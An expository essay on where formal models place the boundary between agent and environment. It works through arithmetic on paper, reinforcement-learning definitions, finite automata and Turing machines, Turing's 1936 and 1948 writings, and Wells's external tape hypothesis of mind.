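# Where the agent-environment boundary lies in formal models of agency

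## Agents, environments and machines: the basic terms

A formal model of agency is a mathematical description of something that acts, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. Most of these models divide the world into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything else in the model and produces observations in response to those actions. The division between them is the agent-environment boundary, and its location varies from model to model.

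When a person adds 47, 86 and 95 on paper, the units come to 18, so the person writes 8 at the foot of the column and a small 1 above the tens. The tens and that 1 come to 22, which makes the total 228. The agent's boundary could be drawn around the brain, which does the adding and chooses each pencil stroke. It could be drawn at the skin, because the person also needs a hand and an eye to work on paper. Or it could be drawn at the edge of the paper, because the small 1 records a carry that the brain would otherwise have to remember. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) retells a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of a person's means of acting and observing, depending on what the person is doing with it.

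### Four tests for a boundary

One way to place the boundary is by influence, so that whatever the agent can set at will counts as part of the agent. The person can write any digit in any blank space and rub it out again, so the pencil marks belong to the agent. The printed figures of the sum do not, because the person cannot change the 47 to a 46 without spoiling the exercise. By this test, the boundary falls within the sheet. It may also move over time, because people gain and lose influence over things. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can itself shift as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow.

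Under the memory test, whatever carries the agent's past is inside the agent. A person adding in their head must hold partial results for a few moments, and carrying adds to the load, according to *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a 2024 review of psychological research. When the person adds on paper, the small 1 written for the carry holds that result instead. It records what the person just did, and the next step depends on it, so by this test the paper is inside the agent.

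Some experimental evidence suggests that objects outside the head can take over part of this work. In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau (2016) had 52 psychology students add eleven single digits, either with their hands flat on the table or while moving numbered wooden tokens. In half of the trials the students also had to repeat the word "the" aloud, which ties up the inner speech that people use to rehearse running totals. Without that burden the tokens made no significant difference, with 56.0% of answers right with hands flat and 63.5% with tokens. With it, the figures were 26.9% and 44.6%. The students with tokens were slower under the burden, at about 51 seconds a sum against 42, and the test of whether tokens help more when memory is busy only just reached significance.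 Tokens also differ from pencil marks, but a token pushed to one side still records that its digit has been added to the total. Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues credit the gain to the "agent-environment system", so they treat the tokens as part of the environment even though the tokens help with remembering.

Integrity gives a different answer. This test counts something as inside the person only if outside events cannot easily rewrite it. A colleague could change the small 1 on the paper into a 3, making the total 248, and the person might never notice. The paper is therefore outside. The person's knowledge that 7 and 6 make 13 is much harder for the colleague to change. The test is a matter of degree, though, since strong drink or a blow to the head can also change how somebody adds. If it required complete protection, very little of the person would count as inside.

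The last criterion is separation, which requires that inside and outside affect each other only through the interface, the set of actions and observations that may cross the boundary. A boundary at the eye and the hand meets this criterion fairly well, because the paper affects the person as light entering the eye and the person affects the paper through the pencil. A boundary around the person and the paper together does not, because spilled coffee and the colleague's eraser change the paper without entering as observations. Separation therefore favours leaving the paper out.

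So the paper is inside the boundary by the memory test, outside it by the integrity and separation tests, and partly inside it by the influence test. The tests can disagree without any of them being faulty, because people want boundaries for different purposes. A teacher has to look at the marks on the paper to predict the pupil's next digit, but will take the paper away to find out whether the pupil can do sums unaided.

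### Agents and environments in symbols

The mathematical definitions are short. In the version of Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, an interface is a pair of finite sets, A for the possible actions and O for the possible observations. A history is a sequence of the two in alternation,

h = a₀ o₁ a₁ o₂ … aₜ₋₁ oₜ,

and H is the set of all histories. Write Δ(A) for the set of probability distributions over A. Then

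- an agent is a function λ: H → Δ(A), which gives a probability for each action after each history;
- an environment is a function e: H × A → Δ(O), which gives a probability for each observation after each history and the action that follows it.

The agent emits an action, the environment returns an observation, both are added to the history, and the cycle repeats. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, given the history or state. On this definition, an agent is therefore a policy that works from histories.

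If the boundary is at the eye and the hand, the adder's actions are things like "write an 8 here" and "look at the next figure", and the observations are the digits that come into view. One sum produces a history of at least a dozen entries. If the boundary is around the person and the sheet together, the only observation is the problem as given, the only action is announcing 228, and the history doesn't include the pencil work.

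A real adder does not consult an unlimited history. Abel and colleagues therefore define a *bounded* agent, which has a finite set S of internal states, a starting state s₀, and two functions:

- a state-update function u: S × A × O → S, which computes the new state from the old state, the last action and the latest observation;
- a policy π: S → Δ(A), which selects the action from the state alone.

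The bounded agent's current state must hold everything the agent retains of its past. Whatever does not fit is lost unless the agent has recorded it in the environment and can go back and look. Such a record is external memory. It lies outside the part of the system that chooses actions, and the agent reaches it by acting and observing. The small 1 pencilled on the paper is external memory if the boundary is at the skin, but part of the agent's state if the boundary is at the edge of the paper.

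Nothing in these functions marks out which side deserves the name of agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, point out that the definitions are symmetric: exchange the sets A and O, and every agent becomes an environment and every environment an agent. The same paper works with a measure that turns the influence test into a number. An agent's *empowerment* over n steps is the largest amount of information that its actions can pass into its observations,

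max over λ of Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n.

Here Aᵢ and Oᵢ are the action and the observation at step i, and I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Suppose the person writes one digit in a blank box and then reads it. Ten digits are possible and the reading depends entirely on the writing, so the empowerment over that box is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. The empowerment over a printed digit is zero. The measure is useful for comparing things on the far side of an interface, but it cannot be used on its own to locate the boundary, because someone must choose the interface before computing it.

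The same difficulty arises in software as with the sheet of paper. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers programs that learn to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the picture before it reaches the neural network that evaluates the possible moves. One can count the shrinking step as part of the environment, so that the agent observes small pictures, or as part of the agent, so that it observes large ones. The program behaves identically either way, but the optimal value function (the highest expected total reward from each state and action) generally differs between the two descriptions.

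Part of the trouble may be that researchers have spent more effort on modelling environments than on modelling agents. Atari programs of this kind come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no agreed model of an agent, and they list the boundary between the two among the open questions. The standard environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next.

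The functions above describe a Cartesian model, in which agent and environment are separate systems that affect each other only through the interface. Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two events that such a model excludes: eating a psychedelic mushroom that alters the computations one thinks with, and dropping an anvil on one's own head. Both events are possible for an embedded agent, which is made of the same material as its environment, because the environment computes the agent and can change it. Every person doing arithmetic with a pencil is embedded in this sense, whichever model describes the arithmetic.

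### Finite automata and Turing machines

The theory of computation has a division much like the one between the adder and the paper.

The simplest machine, the deterministic finite automaton, has no paper to write on. *Deterministic Finite Automata*, lecture notes from the University at Buffalo (2026), defines it by five components: a finite set Q of states, a finite alphabet Σ of input symbols, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, a start state s in Q, and a set F of accepting states. The machine reads its input one symbol at a time, changes state according to δ, and accepts the input if it finishes in a state in F.

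An automaton can check the addition of two numbers with three states: "no carry", "carry" and "wrong". Each input symbol is one column of the sum, made up of the two digits to add and the digit written below them, and the machine reads the columns from right to left. For 47 + 86 = 133, it starts in "no carry" and reads 7, 6 and 3. Since 7 and 6 make 13, the 3 is correct and the machine moves to "carry". It then reads 4, 8 and 3, which is correct with the carry, and stays in "carry" because the sum is again 13. The last column contains only the written 1, which matches the carry, so the machine ends in "no carry", its accepting state. The carry that a person would write on paper is here a state of the machine. Three states are enough for numbers of any length because adding two digits and a carry never produces a carry greater than 1.

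There are other tasks that no such machine can do. A machine with k states can distinguish at most k different input histories, so it cannot, for instance, read an arbitrarily long number and then repeat it. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Notes on Finite Automata*, this limit is an advantage because it makes the automaton a better approximation to an actual computer than a machine whose storage needs have no upper bound fixed in advance.

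A Turing machine, which Alan Turing based on a person calculating on paper, adds that unbounded storage. It has a tape, an unbounded row of squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The remaining part is the control, which comprises a finite set of internal states and a table of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the formal definition as a set of states Q, a set of symbols Σ, a start state and a transition function. With the outputs in the order used here, that function is

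δ: Q × Σ → Q × Σ × {L, R}.

δ maps the current state and the scanned symbol to a new state, a symbol to write in place of the old one, and a move of one square left or right. The machine halts when it reaches a state for which the table has no rule.

Three rules suffice to add 1 to a binary number:

| State | Scanned symbol | New state | New symbol | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | carry | 0 | left |
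| carry | 0 | done | 1 | left |
| carry | blank | done | 1 | left |

Start the machine in the state "carry" on the last digit of 1011, which is eleven. The square in brackets is the one under the head:

- 1 0 1 [1], state "carry"
- 1 0 [1] 0, state "carry"
- 1 [0] 0 0, state "carry"
- [1] 1 0 0, state "done"

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve in binary. Each line of the run is a configuration, which consists of the internal state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. Together, these three determine everything the machine will do from then on, but the internal state alone does not.

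The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a machine that adds two numbers, written on the tape as blocks of 1s with a single 0 between them. A number n takes n + 1 marks, so that zero has a mark too. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0 and changes it to a 1, which joins the blocks. It then moves back and erases one more 1 to correct the count. It needs four working states however large the numbers are. The control stores only the stage that the procedure has reached, never either number.

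A universal machine is a Turing machine that can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is written on its tape. The simulated machine's rules are stored as symbols on the tape, next to the symbols they apply to, and the universal machine compares and copies both in the same way.

### Is the control the agent?

The question for every model that follows is whether the line between control and tape is the line between agent and environment.

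The definitions allow a Turing machine's control to be treated as the agent, and its tape and head position as the environment. The observation is the scanned symbol, and the action is the symbol written together with the move. If each internal state is paired with the symbol under the head, the control meets the definition of a bounded agent, except for which side goes first. The tape and head position meet the definition of an environment because the tape's original contents and the actions so far determine the next symbol scanned.

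One can equally well draw the boundary around the machine's control and tape together. The observation is then the input on the tape, and the action is the output the machine leaves there. The tape's contents become part of the agent's state. Since the tape has no fixed limit, neither does the number of possible states, so the agent is no longer bounded.

The choice of boundary determines which of a Turing machine's abilities belong to the agent. If the tape is part of the environment, the agent is only a finite automaton that can move along the tape and write on it, and it relies on the tape to compute anything a finite automaton alone could not. If the tape is part of the agent, the agent has unlimited memory, most of which it cannot see at any moment.

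## Turing's machine, 1936 to 1948

The Turing machine began as a description of a "computer", which at the time meant a person who calculated, usually with pencil and paper. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to define everything such a person could work out by following fixed rules. The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, is to find a general method for telling whether any given formula of logic is provable. To prove that no such method exists, Turing needed an exact definition of a method.

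Turing opens the account by comparing "a man in the process of computing a real number" to a machine with a finite number of conditions, which he calls m-configurations and later writers call internal states. The machine "is supplied with" a tape, "the analogue of paper", which runs through it. This wording places the tape outside the machine, as the paper is outside the person. Turing also defines the machine's moves as "changes of the machine and tape", as if the two were separate.

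Turing describes the scanned symbol as "in the machine", and as the only symbol of which the machine is "directly aware", so a symbol enters the machine when its square comes under the head and leaves when the tape moves on. For a person computing by hand, the equivalent is the digit they are looking at. The square under the head is probably best understood as the interface, since it carries both the observation and part of the action.

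Turing places memory in the control: the machine can "effectively remember" symbols it scanned earlier by changing its internal state. The tape instead holds the digits of the number being computed, which are permanent, and rough notes to "assist the memory", which are the only symbols liable to erasure.

In *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, Dresner argues that the common textbook description of the tape as the machine's memory is an anachronism when applied to the 1936 paper. Turing justifies his definition in advance on the grounds that "the human memory is necessarily limited". This remark would make no sense if the tape stood for human memory, because the tape is the machine's only unlimited part. The internal states are finite in number, so they can represent a limited memory. Dresner adds that they do so without holding copies of symbols. A machine remembers having scanned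 a 1 only in that it then behaves differently than it would have after a 0.

As a reading of Turing's words this is hard to fault, and the phrase about rough notes supports it. Dresner also reports a suggestion by Judson Webb that one could call the tape external memory, much as books are an extension of a reader's memory, and accepts this so long as nobody confuses it with the capacity to remember. (The psychologist Andrew Wells later built a theory of the mind on a tape that lies outside it.)

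However, the four tests do not all agree with Turing's wording. An ordinary computing machine in the 1936 paper starts with a blank tape, so the machine itself printed every symbol the head later finds there. Under the influence test, the whole tape would belong to the machine. If the tape is an environment, it is an unusual one, because it gives the agent only its own past actions. Turing also briefly mentions the choice machine, which stops at certain points until an external operator makes an arbitrary choice. That operator is closer to the environment of later models than the tape is.

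### Trading states for symbols

The first example in Turing's paper comes in two versions, which keep their memory in different places. The machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, on alternate squares of a blank tape. The longer version has four internal states, in which it prints 0, skips a square, prints 1 and skips another square before starting again. The head scans only blank squares, so the internal state alone determines which digit comes next. The shorter version has a single internal state. If the scanned square is blank, the machine prints 0. If it finds a 0, it moves two squares right and prints 1, and if it finds a 1, it moves two squares right and prints 0. The next digit therefore depends on the last digit on the tape. Turing offers this version only as a way to simplify the table, and it depends on allowing several moves in one rule, which hides some of the steps the machine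 must keep track of.

Turing generalizes the exchange in section 9 of the paper, which defends the definition. What a person does at any moment of a calculation depends on the symbols they are observing and on their "state of mind", and Turing argues that both are limited. Nobody can take in more than a certain number of squares at a glance. A reader looking up Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare its number with the one in the reference figure by figure, perhaps ticking figures off in pencil. If there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. Dresner finds this argument unconvincing and thinks the better reason for finiteness is that nobody could communicate an infinite list of rules. Turing does not regard the limit on states of mind as serious, because a person who seems to need more complicated ones can write more symbols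 on the tape instead.

In part III of the same section, Turing imagines a person who breaks off work, goes away and forgets all about it. To resume later, the person must leave a note explaining how to continue, and this note is the counterpart of the state of mind. Turing then supposes that at each sitting the person reads the note, carries out only one step and writes the next note. For the sum 47 + 86 + 95, one note might read "8 written under the units, 1 to carry, tens column next". The symbols on the tape, followed by a separating mark and the note, form a single string that Turing calls the state formula. Each state formula determines the next, so a machine given the rule connecting them can write them all out in order.

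By the memory test, the record no longer includes the person, because everything about the calculation that changes from one sitting to the next is on the paper. The person must still be able to read a note, do one step and write another note, but that ability is the same at every sitting. Similarly, Turing's universal machine writes out the successive configurations of the machine it imitates. Each configuration is a row of symbols with the internal state inserted beside the scanned symbol, so the tape holds the imitated machine's current state as well as its rules.

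The argument from states of mind and the argument from written notes lead to the same definition of computability but draw the line between person and paper in different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* calls the argument from states of mind the bolder one. It also quotes the logician Alonzo Church's 1937 review of Turing's paper, which counted "a human calculator, provided with pencil and paper and explicit instructions" as a kind of Turing machine. Church's description draws the line in a third place, with the person, the paper and the rules all inside the machine.

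### Parity in the control and on the tape

A parity calculation illustrates the exchange. The parity of a string of binary digits is even or odd according to how many 1s it contains. A machine can keep the running parity in its control by having two internal states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even" at the leftmost digit and moves right, changing state whenever it scans a 1, and halts at the first blank. On 1101, it changes from "even" to "odd" and back to "even", stays there for the 0, and ends in "odd". It makes four moves and writes nothing new.

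To keep the running value on the tape instead, put an E, for even, in the square to the left of the digits and use these rules:

| State | Scanned symbol | New state | New symbol | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0 | read | x | right |
| read | 1 | flip | x | left |
| read | x | read | x | right |
| flip | x | flip | x | left |
| flip | E | read | O | right |
| flip | O | read | E | right |

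The machine starts in the "read" state on the first digit. It crosses off each digit, and whenever it reads a 1 it moves back to the marked square, changes E to O or O to E, and returns. On 1101 it halts after 18 moves with an O in the marked square, which is the right answer.

Both machines have two internal states, but in the second they record only what the machine is doing at the moment. An observer would have to read the running parity from the marked square. Changing the E there to an O halfway through makes the final answer wrong, whereas in the version with "even" and "odd" states, changing a digit that the head has already passed makes no difference. Moving the parity from the internal states to the tape therefore gives the same answer if nothing interferes, but leaves the memory less protected. The computation also takes longer, because the head has to travel to the marked square.

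The second machine's control still stores some information. While it is in "flip", only the internal state records that the machine has read a 1 and not yet counted it.

### How small and how large the control can be

Claude Shannon's 1956 paper *A Universal Turing Machine with Two Internal States* showed how to convert any Turing machine with n internal states and m symbols into one that does the same work with two states and 4mn + m symbols. Applied to a universal machine, this procedure produces a universal machine with two states.

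A square away from the head holds one of the m original symbols. A square near the head may hold a compound symbol, which records an original symbol, one of the n original states, whether the square is sending or receiving the state, and whether the neighbouring square involved is to the left or right. The construction therefore uses m × n × 2 × 2 compound symbols, plus the m original ones.

The original machine carries its internal state along whenever its head moves. The converted machine has only two states, so it has to transfer the number of the original state from the old square to the new one in steps. The head moves back and forth between the two squares, and each round trip lowers the number in the old square by one and raises the number in the new square by one. When the old number runs out, the old square becomes plain again and the simulated machine is ready for its next step.

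*On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, 2026) describes a closely related method that Kenichi Morita devised for reversible machines, those in which every configuration has at most one possible predecessor. Morita's conversion uses four internal states, and a single simulated step that moves right into state number j takes 2j + 3 real steps. Yokoyama's improved conversions reduce the number of symbols in the smallest known three-state universal reversible machine from 36,654 to 600.

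Shannon's formula also gives more symbols than a two-state universal machine needs. It gives 4 × 4 × 7 + 4 = 116 symbols for a two-state version of the universal machine with 7 states and 4 symbols that Marvin Minsky found in 1962. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Woods and Neary, 2009) lists a two-state universal machine by Yurii Rogozhin with only 18 symbols.

Shannon claimed that a machine with only one internal state, and so no memory in its control, can't be universal. According to Woods and Neary, two later authors found his proof insufficiently general because his definition of universality was too strict, and a further proof then settled the matter. When the head of a one-state machine arrives at a square, it brings no information except that it has arrived. Yokoyama proves, with a version checked in the proof language Lean, that reversible machines have the same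 problem even with two states. Their internal state always matches the direction of the last move, so when the head returns to one part of the tape, its state carries no information from the other part. An ordinary two-state machine can cross between the two parts in either state, so it can carry one bit across each time.

These limits apply to machines with a single tape. Woods and Neary also list a universal machine by Philip Hooper that has one internal state, two symbols and four tapes, one of them a loop that holds the program to be simulated. Because it has only one state, its control stores no information. On a machine with several tapes, one head can stay where it is, and the symbol beneath it can do everything that an internal state does. The machine can read and change that symbol at every step without moving the head, so the symbol counts as part of a tape only by definition.

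The line can also move the other way, so that the control takes in the tape. Consider a machine with 5 internal states and 2 symbols on a tape of just 10 squares, whose head stays put if a rule would take it past either end. There are 5 possible internal states, 10 positions for the head and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill the tape. The configuration as a whole can therefore take

5 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 51,200

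values, and each value determines the next unless the machine halts. The machine and its tape are together a single finite automaton with 51,200 states. If it has not halted after 51,200 moves it must have repeated a configuration, and it will then go round the same loop for ever. Anyone can find out whether it halts by waiting long enough, which isn't true of Turing machines in general.

Every real computer has limited storage, so it too is one very large automaton. Rabin and Scott, whose 1959 paper gave the theory of finite automata much of its present form, preferred that model for physical machines. But nobody describes a particular computer that way, because the description would be too long. The 51,200-state automaton needs a list of 51,200 entries, one for each state. Described as a control and a tape, the same machine needs at most ten rules, one for each combination of internal state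 and scanned symbol. If the tape grows to 20 squares, the ten rules stay the same, while the single automaton grows to more than 104 million states. The division between control and tape is therefore useful even when the tape is finite, because it shortens the description, but that is no reason to call one side the agent.

An unbounded tape cannot be absorbed in this way without making the number of states infinite. This matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a machine with an infinite table could print any real number by having its Nth state print the Nth digit. It could also have the answers to the decision problem built in. Treating a Turing machine's control and tape as one system doesn't have this effect, since the system still follows a finite table even though it may have infinitely many configurations. Turing's definition requires the rules to be finite,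 and they remain so wherever one draws the boundary.

### Paper and screwdrivers

After breaking codes during the war, Turing designed an electronic computer, the ACE, for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In 1948 he wrote a report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, on whether machines could behave intelligently. The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, thought it a "schoolboy essay", and it remained unpublished until 1968, according to *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013).

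In his 1948 report, Turing described the 1936 machine as having "an infinite memory capacity obtained in the form of an infinite tape", a phrase that Dresner highlights. In 1936 Turing had justified the machine's design by the limits of human memory. Dresner concludes that Turing had changed his position, and cites a suggestion by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges that working with real computing machinery was at least part of the reason. In 1950 Turing compared a digital computer's store to a human computer's paper, and added that part of the store would correspond to the person's memory to the extent that the person calculates in their head.

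In the 1948 report, Turing also distinguishes two extremes of outside interference with a machine. "Screwdriver interference" means replacing parts of the machine, while "paper interference" means only giving it information, which then alters its behaviour. The distinction resembles the one between an event that breaks through an agent's boundary and an observation that arrives through the interface.

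Turing then argues that the difference is not so radical, because universal machines exist. To make the parity machine add 1 to a number instead, somebody with a screwdriver would have to replace its rules. But if a universal machine is imitating the parity machine, writing the rules for adding 1 on the tape in place of the rules for parity has the same effect.

The argument holds only for universal machines, since no string of 0s and 1s can make the original parity machine add. It also doesn't make the two kinds of interference equivalent. Physical tampering can damage the universal machine's own table, but a new description on the tape leaves that table unchanged. The integrity test therefore gives different results for the universal machine and the machine it imitates, since anyone who can write on the tape can change everything about the imitated machine.

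Turing's report defines a machine as the relation between its possible configurations at one moment and the next. For the 10-square machine, this relation is the list of 51,200 configurations with the successor of each. The machine moves from one configuration to another in the list but cannot change an entry. Even when a program overwrites its own instructions on the tape, the machine follows the same relation, from a configuration with the old instructions to one with the new. Turing therefore calls talk of a machine changing itself "a nonsensical form of phraseology", although a convenient one.

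Turing does allow a looser sense of self-modification. One can divide a machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones, and regard the machine as unaltered so long as it performs only normal ones. His example is the ACE, in which large parts of the storage would usually hold tables of instructions. When the computer's own operations altered those parts, people would naturally say it was modifying itself. Turing warns that the idea is of little interest unless one makes the division very carefully. Self-modification in this sense depends on dividing the machine's storage into instructions and data, and that division is not part of the configurations themselves.

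### A machine trained by pleasure and pain

Turing needed such a boundary to describe a machine that learns. The 1948 report introduces several "unorganised machines", which start out largely random and acquire a purpose through interference from outside. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) credits the report with introducing both neural network training and reinforcement learning. The networks are the A-type and B-type machines, built from simple units that resemble neurons. The forerunner of reinforcement learning is the P-type machine. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) note that it is not neuron-like, and according to *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011), it is not a special case of the A-type.

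A P-type machine is a Turing machine without a tape and with most of its table missing. Turing calls its state the *situation*, a number s between 1 and N, and its table the *character*. The situation changes as the machine runs, but a change of character is what we like to think of as a change in the machine itself, and Turing here speaks of it loosely in that way.

In each situation the machine performs some act and moves to one of two situations, whose numbers are the remainders when 2s and 2s + 1 are divided by N. With N = 1,000, for example, situation 700 leads to 400 or 401. The machine's design fixes how it chooses between the two. In some situations the choice depends on an outside signal on a "sense line", and in others on an internal switch, or "memory unit". In the remaining situations the choice depends on the character, and these are the only situations that training can affect.

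The entry for such a situation starts out as "uncertain". When the machine reaches that situation, it chooses at random and writes its choice into the table as a tentative entry. Suppose it goes from 700 to 401. If it returns to 700 before the teacher has intervened, it goes to 401 again. When the teacher sends a pleasure signal, every tentative entry becomes definite, and from then on 700 always leads to 401. A pain signal leaves definite entries unchanged but turns all tentative ones back to uncertain, so the machine chooses at random again the next time it reaches each of them. The signals are crude because each applies to every recent choice at once, including choices that had nothing to do with what the teacher liked or disliked.

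Turing wanted to train a P-type machine into a universal machine, which needs a good deal of memory. The machine's memory units were scattered at random among the situations, and organising them into a usable store would have been difficult, so Turing gave the machine a "systematic external memory", such as a tape. The machine's "externally visible" actions would then include moving along the tape and changing the symbol on it, and one of its sense lines would carry the scanned symbol.

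The version that Turing trained had two such memories. One was a ring of 64 squares, which the machine scanned one at a time. The other was a main memory of 2³² binary digits, more than four billion. The digits on the ring's 32 even-numbered squares formed the address of one place in the main memory. The machine could read or change the digit at that place, but to reach another place it had to go round the ring and alter the address.

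| Part of the machine | What changes it | How it reaches the control |
|---|---|---|
| Character | random choices, pleasure and pain | chooses the next situation directly |
| Three memory units | the machine's internal acts | choose the next situation directly |
| Ring of 64 squares | visible actions: moving, changing the symbol | sense line 1 |
| Main memory of 2³² digits | visible actions: printing 0 or 1 | sense line 2 |

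Three more sense lines were left for the teacher, as well as six further visible actions. The suggested number of situations was about 1,000.

The training worked, although Turing found the method "a little disappointing". He first ran the machine under continuous pain, which kept the trainable entries uncertain, and watched its visible actions for some thousands of moments to work out which situation was which. He then decided what the finished table should contain. After that, he let the machine wander, giving pain for wrong choices and pleasure for right ones until the table matched the plan. The teacher had in effect written the program beforehand and used the two signals to enter it. Copeland and Proudfoot observe that Turing had hoped for something closer to the way a child learns. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* reports later experiments with simpler P-type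 machines, which had no memory units and in which pleasure and pain governed every choice of the next situation.

The finished machine followed 128-digit instructions, each made up of four addresses in the main memory. It read the digits p and q at two of these addresses, wrote 1 − pq at the third, and went to the fourth for its next instruction. That operation gives 0 when both digits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, and repeating it is enough to build any logical function.

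In this model the tape is on the environment's side of the interface. The machine affects the tape through visible actions, as it does anything else, and reads it through the same kind of line that the teacher uses to send signals. Pleasure and pain change the machine's character but do not directly change the tape. Researchers returned to this arrangement in the 2010s with neural networks that learn to operate an external memory.

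The P-type machine complicates Dresner's account of how Turing changed his mind. The 1948 report describes the tape as memory, which the 1936 paper did not. But when Turing had to train a machine to use a tape, he made it an *external* memory, which left it roughly where it had been in 1936. His reason seems to have been practical. A teacher with only two signals could hope to shape a table of 1,000 situations, but not to create an orderly store of four billion digits, so Turing supplied the store ready-made.

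Turing had no electronic computer to run the P-type machine on, so he worked through its behaviour by hand. He recommended keeping the character on a separate sheet, with tentative entries in pencil and definite entries in ink. Both the character, which was inside the machine, and the tape, which was outside it, were marks on paper.

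## Is the tape inside or outside the mind?

In Turing's description of a person calculating, the paper, which corresponds to the machine's tape, is outside the person. Most of the philosophers and psychologists who later used the Turing machine as a model of the mind placed the tape inside the head, so that the control and tape together represented the brain. Under the psychologist Andrew Wells's external tape hypothesis, by contrast, a person's nervous system is the control of a Turing machine, and selected parts of the surrounding world are its tape.

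### The tape in the head

The philosopher Hilary Putnam was one of the first to develop the comparison between minds and Turing machines. *The External Tape Hypothesis* (Wells, 1994) quotes a passage in which Putnam gives the machine sense organs that print "reports" on its tape, and motor organs that act whenever the machine prints certain "operant" symbols there. For example, when it starts to rain, the machine's eye prints RAIN on a square. The control, which has access to the rain only through this report, scans the square and consults whatever else the tape holds about rain. It then prints UMBRELLA, and the arm opens an umbrella.

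This arrangement puts the interface at the sense organs and limbs and makes the tape the agent's own memory. In 1980 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used it to argue that psychologists should study the inner symbols and ignore the outside world, a strategy known as methodological solipsism. Fodor called the devices that write on the tape "oracles". A Turing machine responds only to the form of its symbols, so once an oracle has written RAIN, the computation is the same whether or not it is raining.

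In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that brains and digital computers are both intelligent because they store and manipulate symbols. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands explain in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (2026) that such a system needs internal symbols to keep its states consistently matched to the world. Newell connected the symbols to the world through two operations, "input" and "behave", but took both as given, so his theory starts after the world has been converted into symbols.

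The idea of an internal tape is attractive because people can plan a journey with their eyes shut or add 47 and 86 in bed, which suggests that they have something to work on besides what is in front of them. Wells suspects that engineering also influenced the idea. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, spent much of its time idle because its internal memory was tiny and information reached it slowly from outside. Later designers enlarged the memory and stored both the program and the data in it, so that a machine could finish a job without further contact with the world. Theorists who modelled the mind on computers copied this self-sufficiency, although the engineers had wanted it for speed and not because people work that way.

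*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) also does without the tape, replacing printing on it with "sensory inputs" and "motor outputs". A table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output for every combination of a current state and a full set of inputs. This is much like the bounded agent defined earlier, with a finite number of states and no external store. Putnam admits that everything fits some such table under some description, so the table alone does not determine where an organism ends. He therefore adds a condition that a creature that feels pain must not divide into parts that separately have the kind of organization that pain requires. This stops a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain, and it would also exclude two people who share a notebook. One person with a notebook seems to meet the condition, because a notebook has no such organization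 of its own, so the condition does not settle whether the notebook is part of the person.

### Wells's argument

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) anticipated the external tape in *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, which models the brain as a net of simplified neurons, each of which either fires or does not fire at any moment. Near the end, they consider a net "furnished with a tape", with scanners attached to its incoming nerves and with outgoing nerves that can carry out the necessary movements. Such a net can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. A net with loops but no tape can compute only some of those numbers. The loops let activity circulate, which gives the net some memory, but n neurons with two states each have only 2ⁿ joint states, so the net alone is a finite automaton.

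McCulloch and Pitts did not suggest that any real creature's surroundings serve as its tape. Wells does, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Turing's machine is a model of a person using paper. The control corresponds to the person and the tape to the paper.
2. A brain is a finite network of neurons, so at any given time it is a finite automaton.
3. A finite automaton alone cannot do everything that a person with unlimited paper can do.
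4. The extra ability comes from combining the brain with the paper, which the person reaches by reading and writing.
5. People use other parts of their surroundings in much the same way. The best general model of thinking is therefore a Turing machine with the nervous system as its control and parts of the environment as its tape.

Turing's wording supports the first step. The second treats learning as a change from one automaton to another, which is how Wells describes training an artificial neural network. The third concerns what is possible in principle, because a person with a lifetime's supply of paper is also a finite system. The last step is the riskiest because it extends a model of pencil-and-paper calculation to behaviour in general.

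Wells supports that extension with the example of a pedestrian told to turn left at the first set of traffic lights. While the pedestrian walks, the state of mind "looking for lights" seems to control what they do, and side streets make no difference. When the lights come into view, they trigger the turn. A Turing machine behaves similarly when it moves along its tape in one state until it finds a particular symbol and then changes direction. In both cases, the internal state and the thing observed together determine the next action.

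Wells (2005), in *Algorists, algorithms, and complexity*, uses cooking to distinguish ordinary machines from universal ones. Wells can boil an egg without consulting instructions, so an ordinary machine can model this activity. To make green beans in a spicy tomato sauce, he has to follow a recipe. The recipe is in the environment, and a cook who can read recipes can make a different dish by opening the book at a different page. Similarly, a universal machine performs a different computation when somebody changes the description on its tape.

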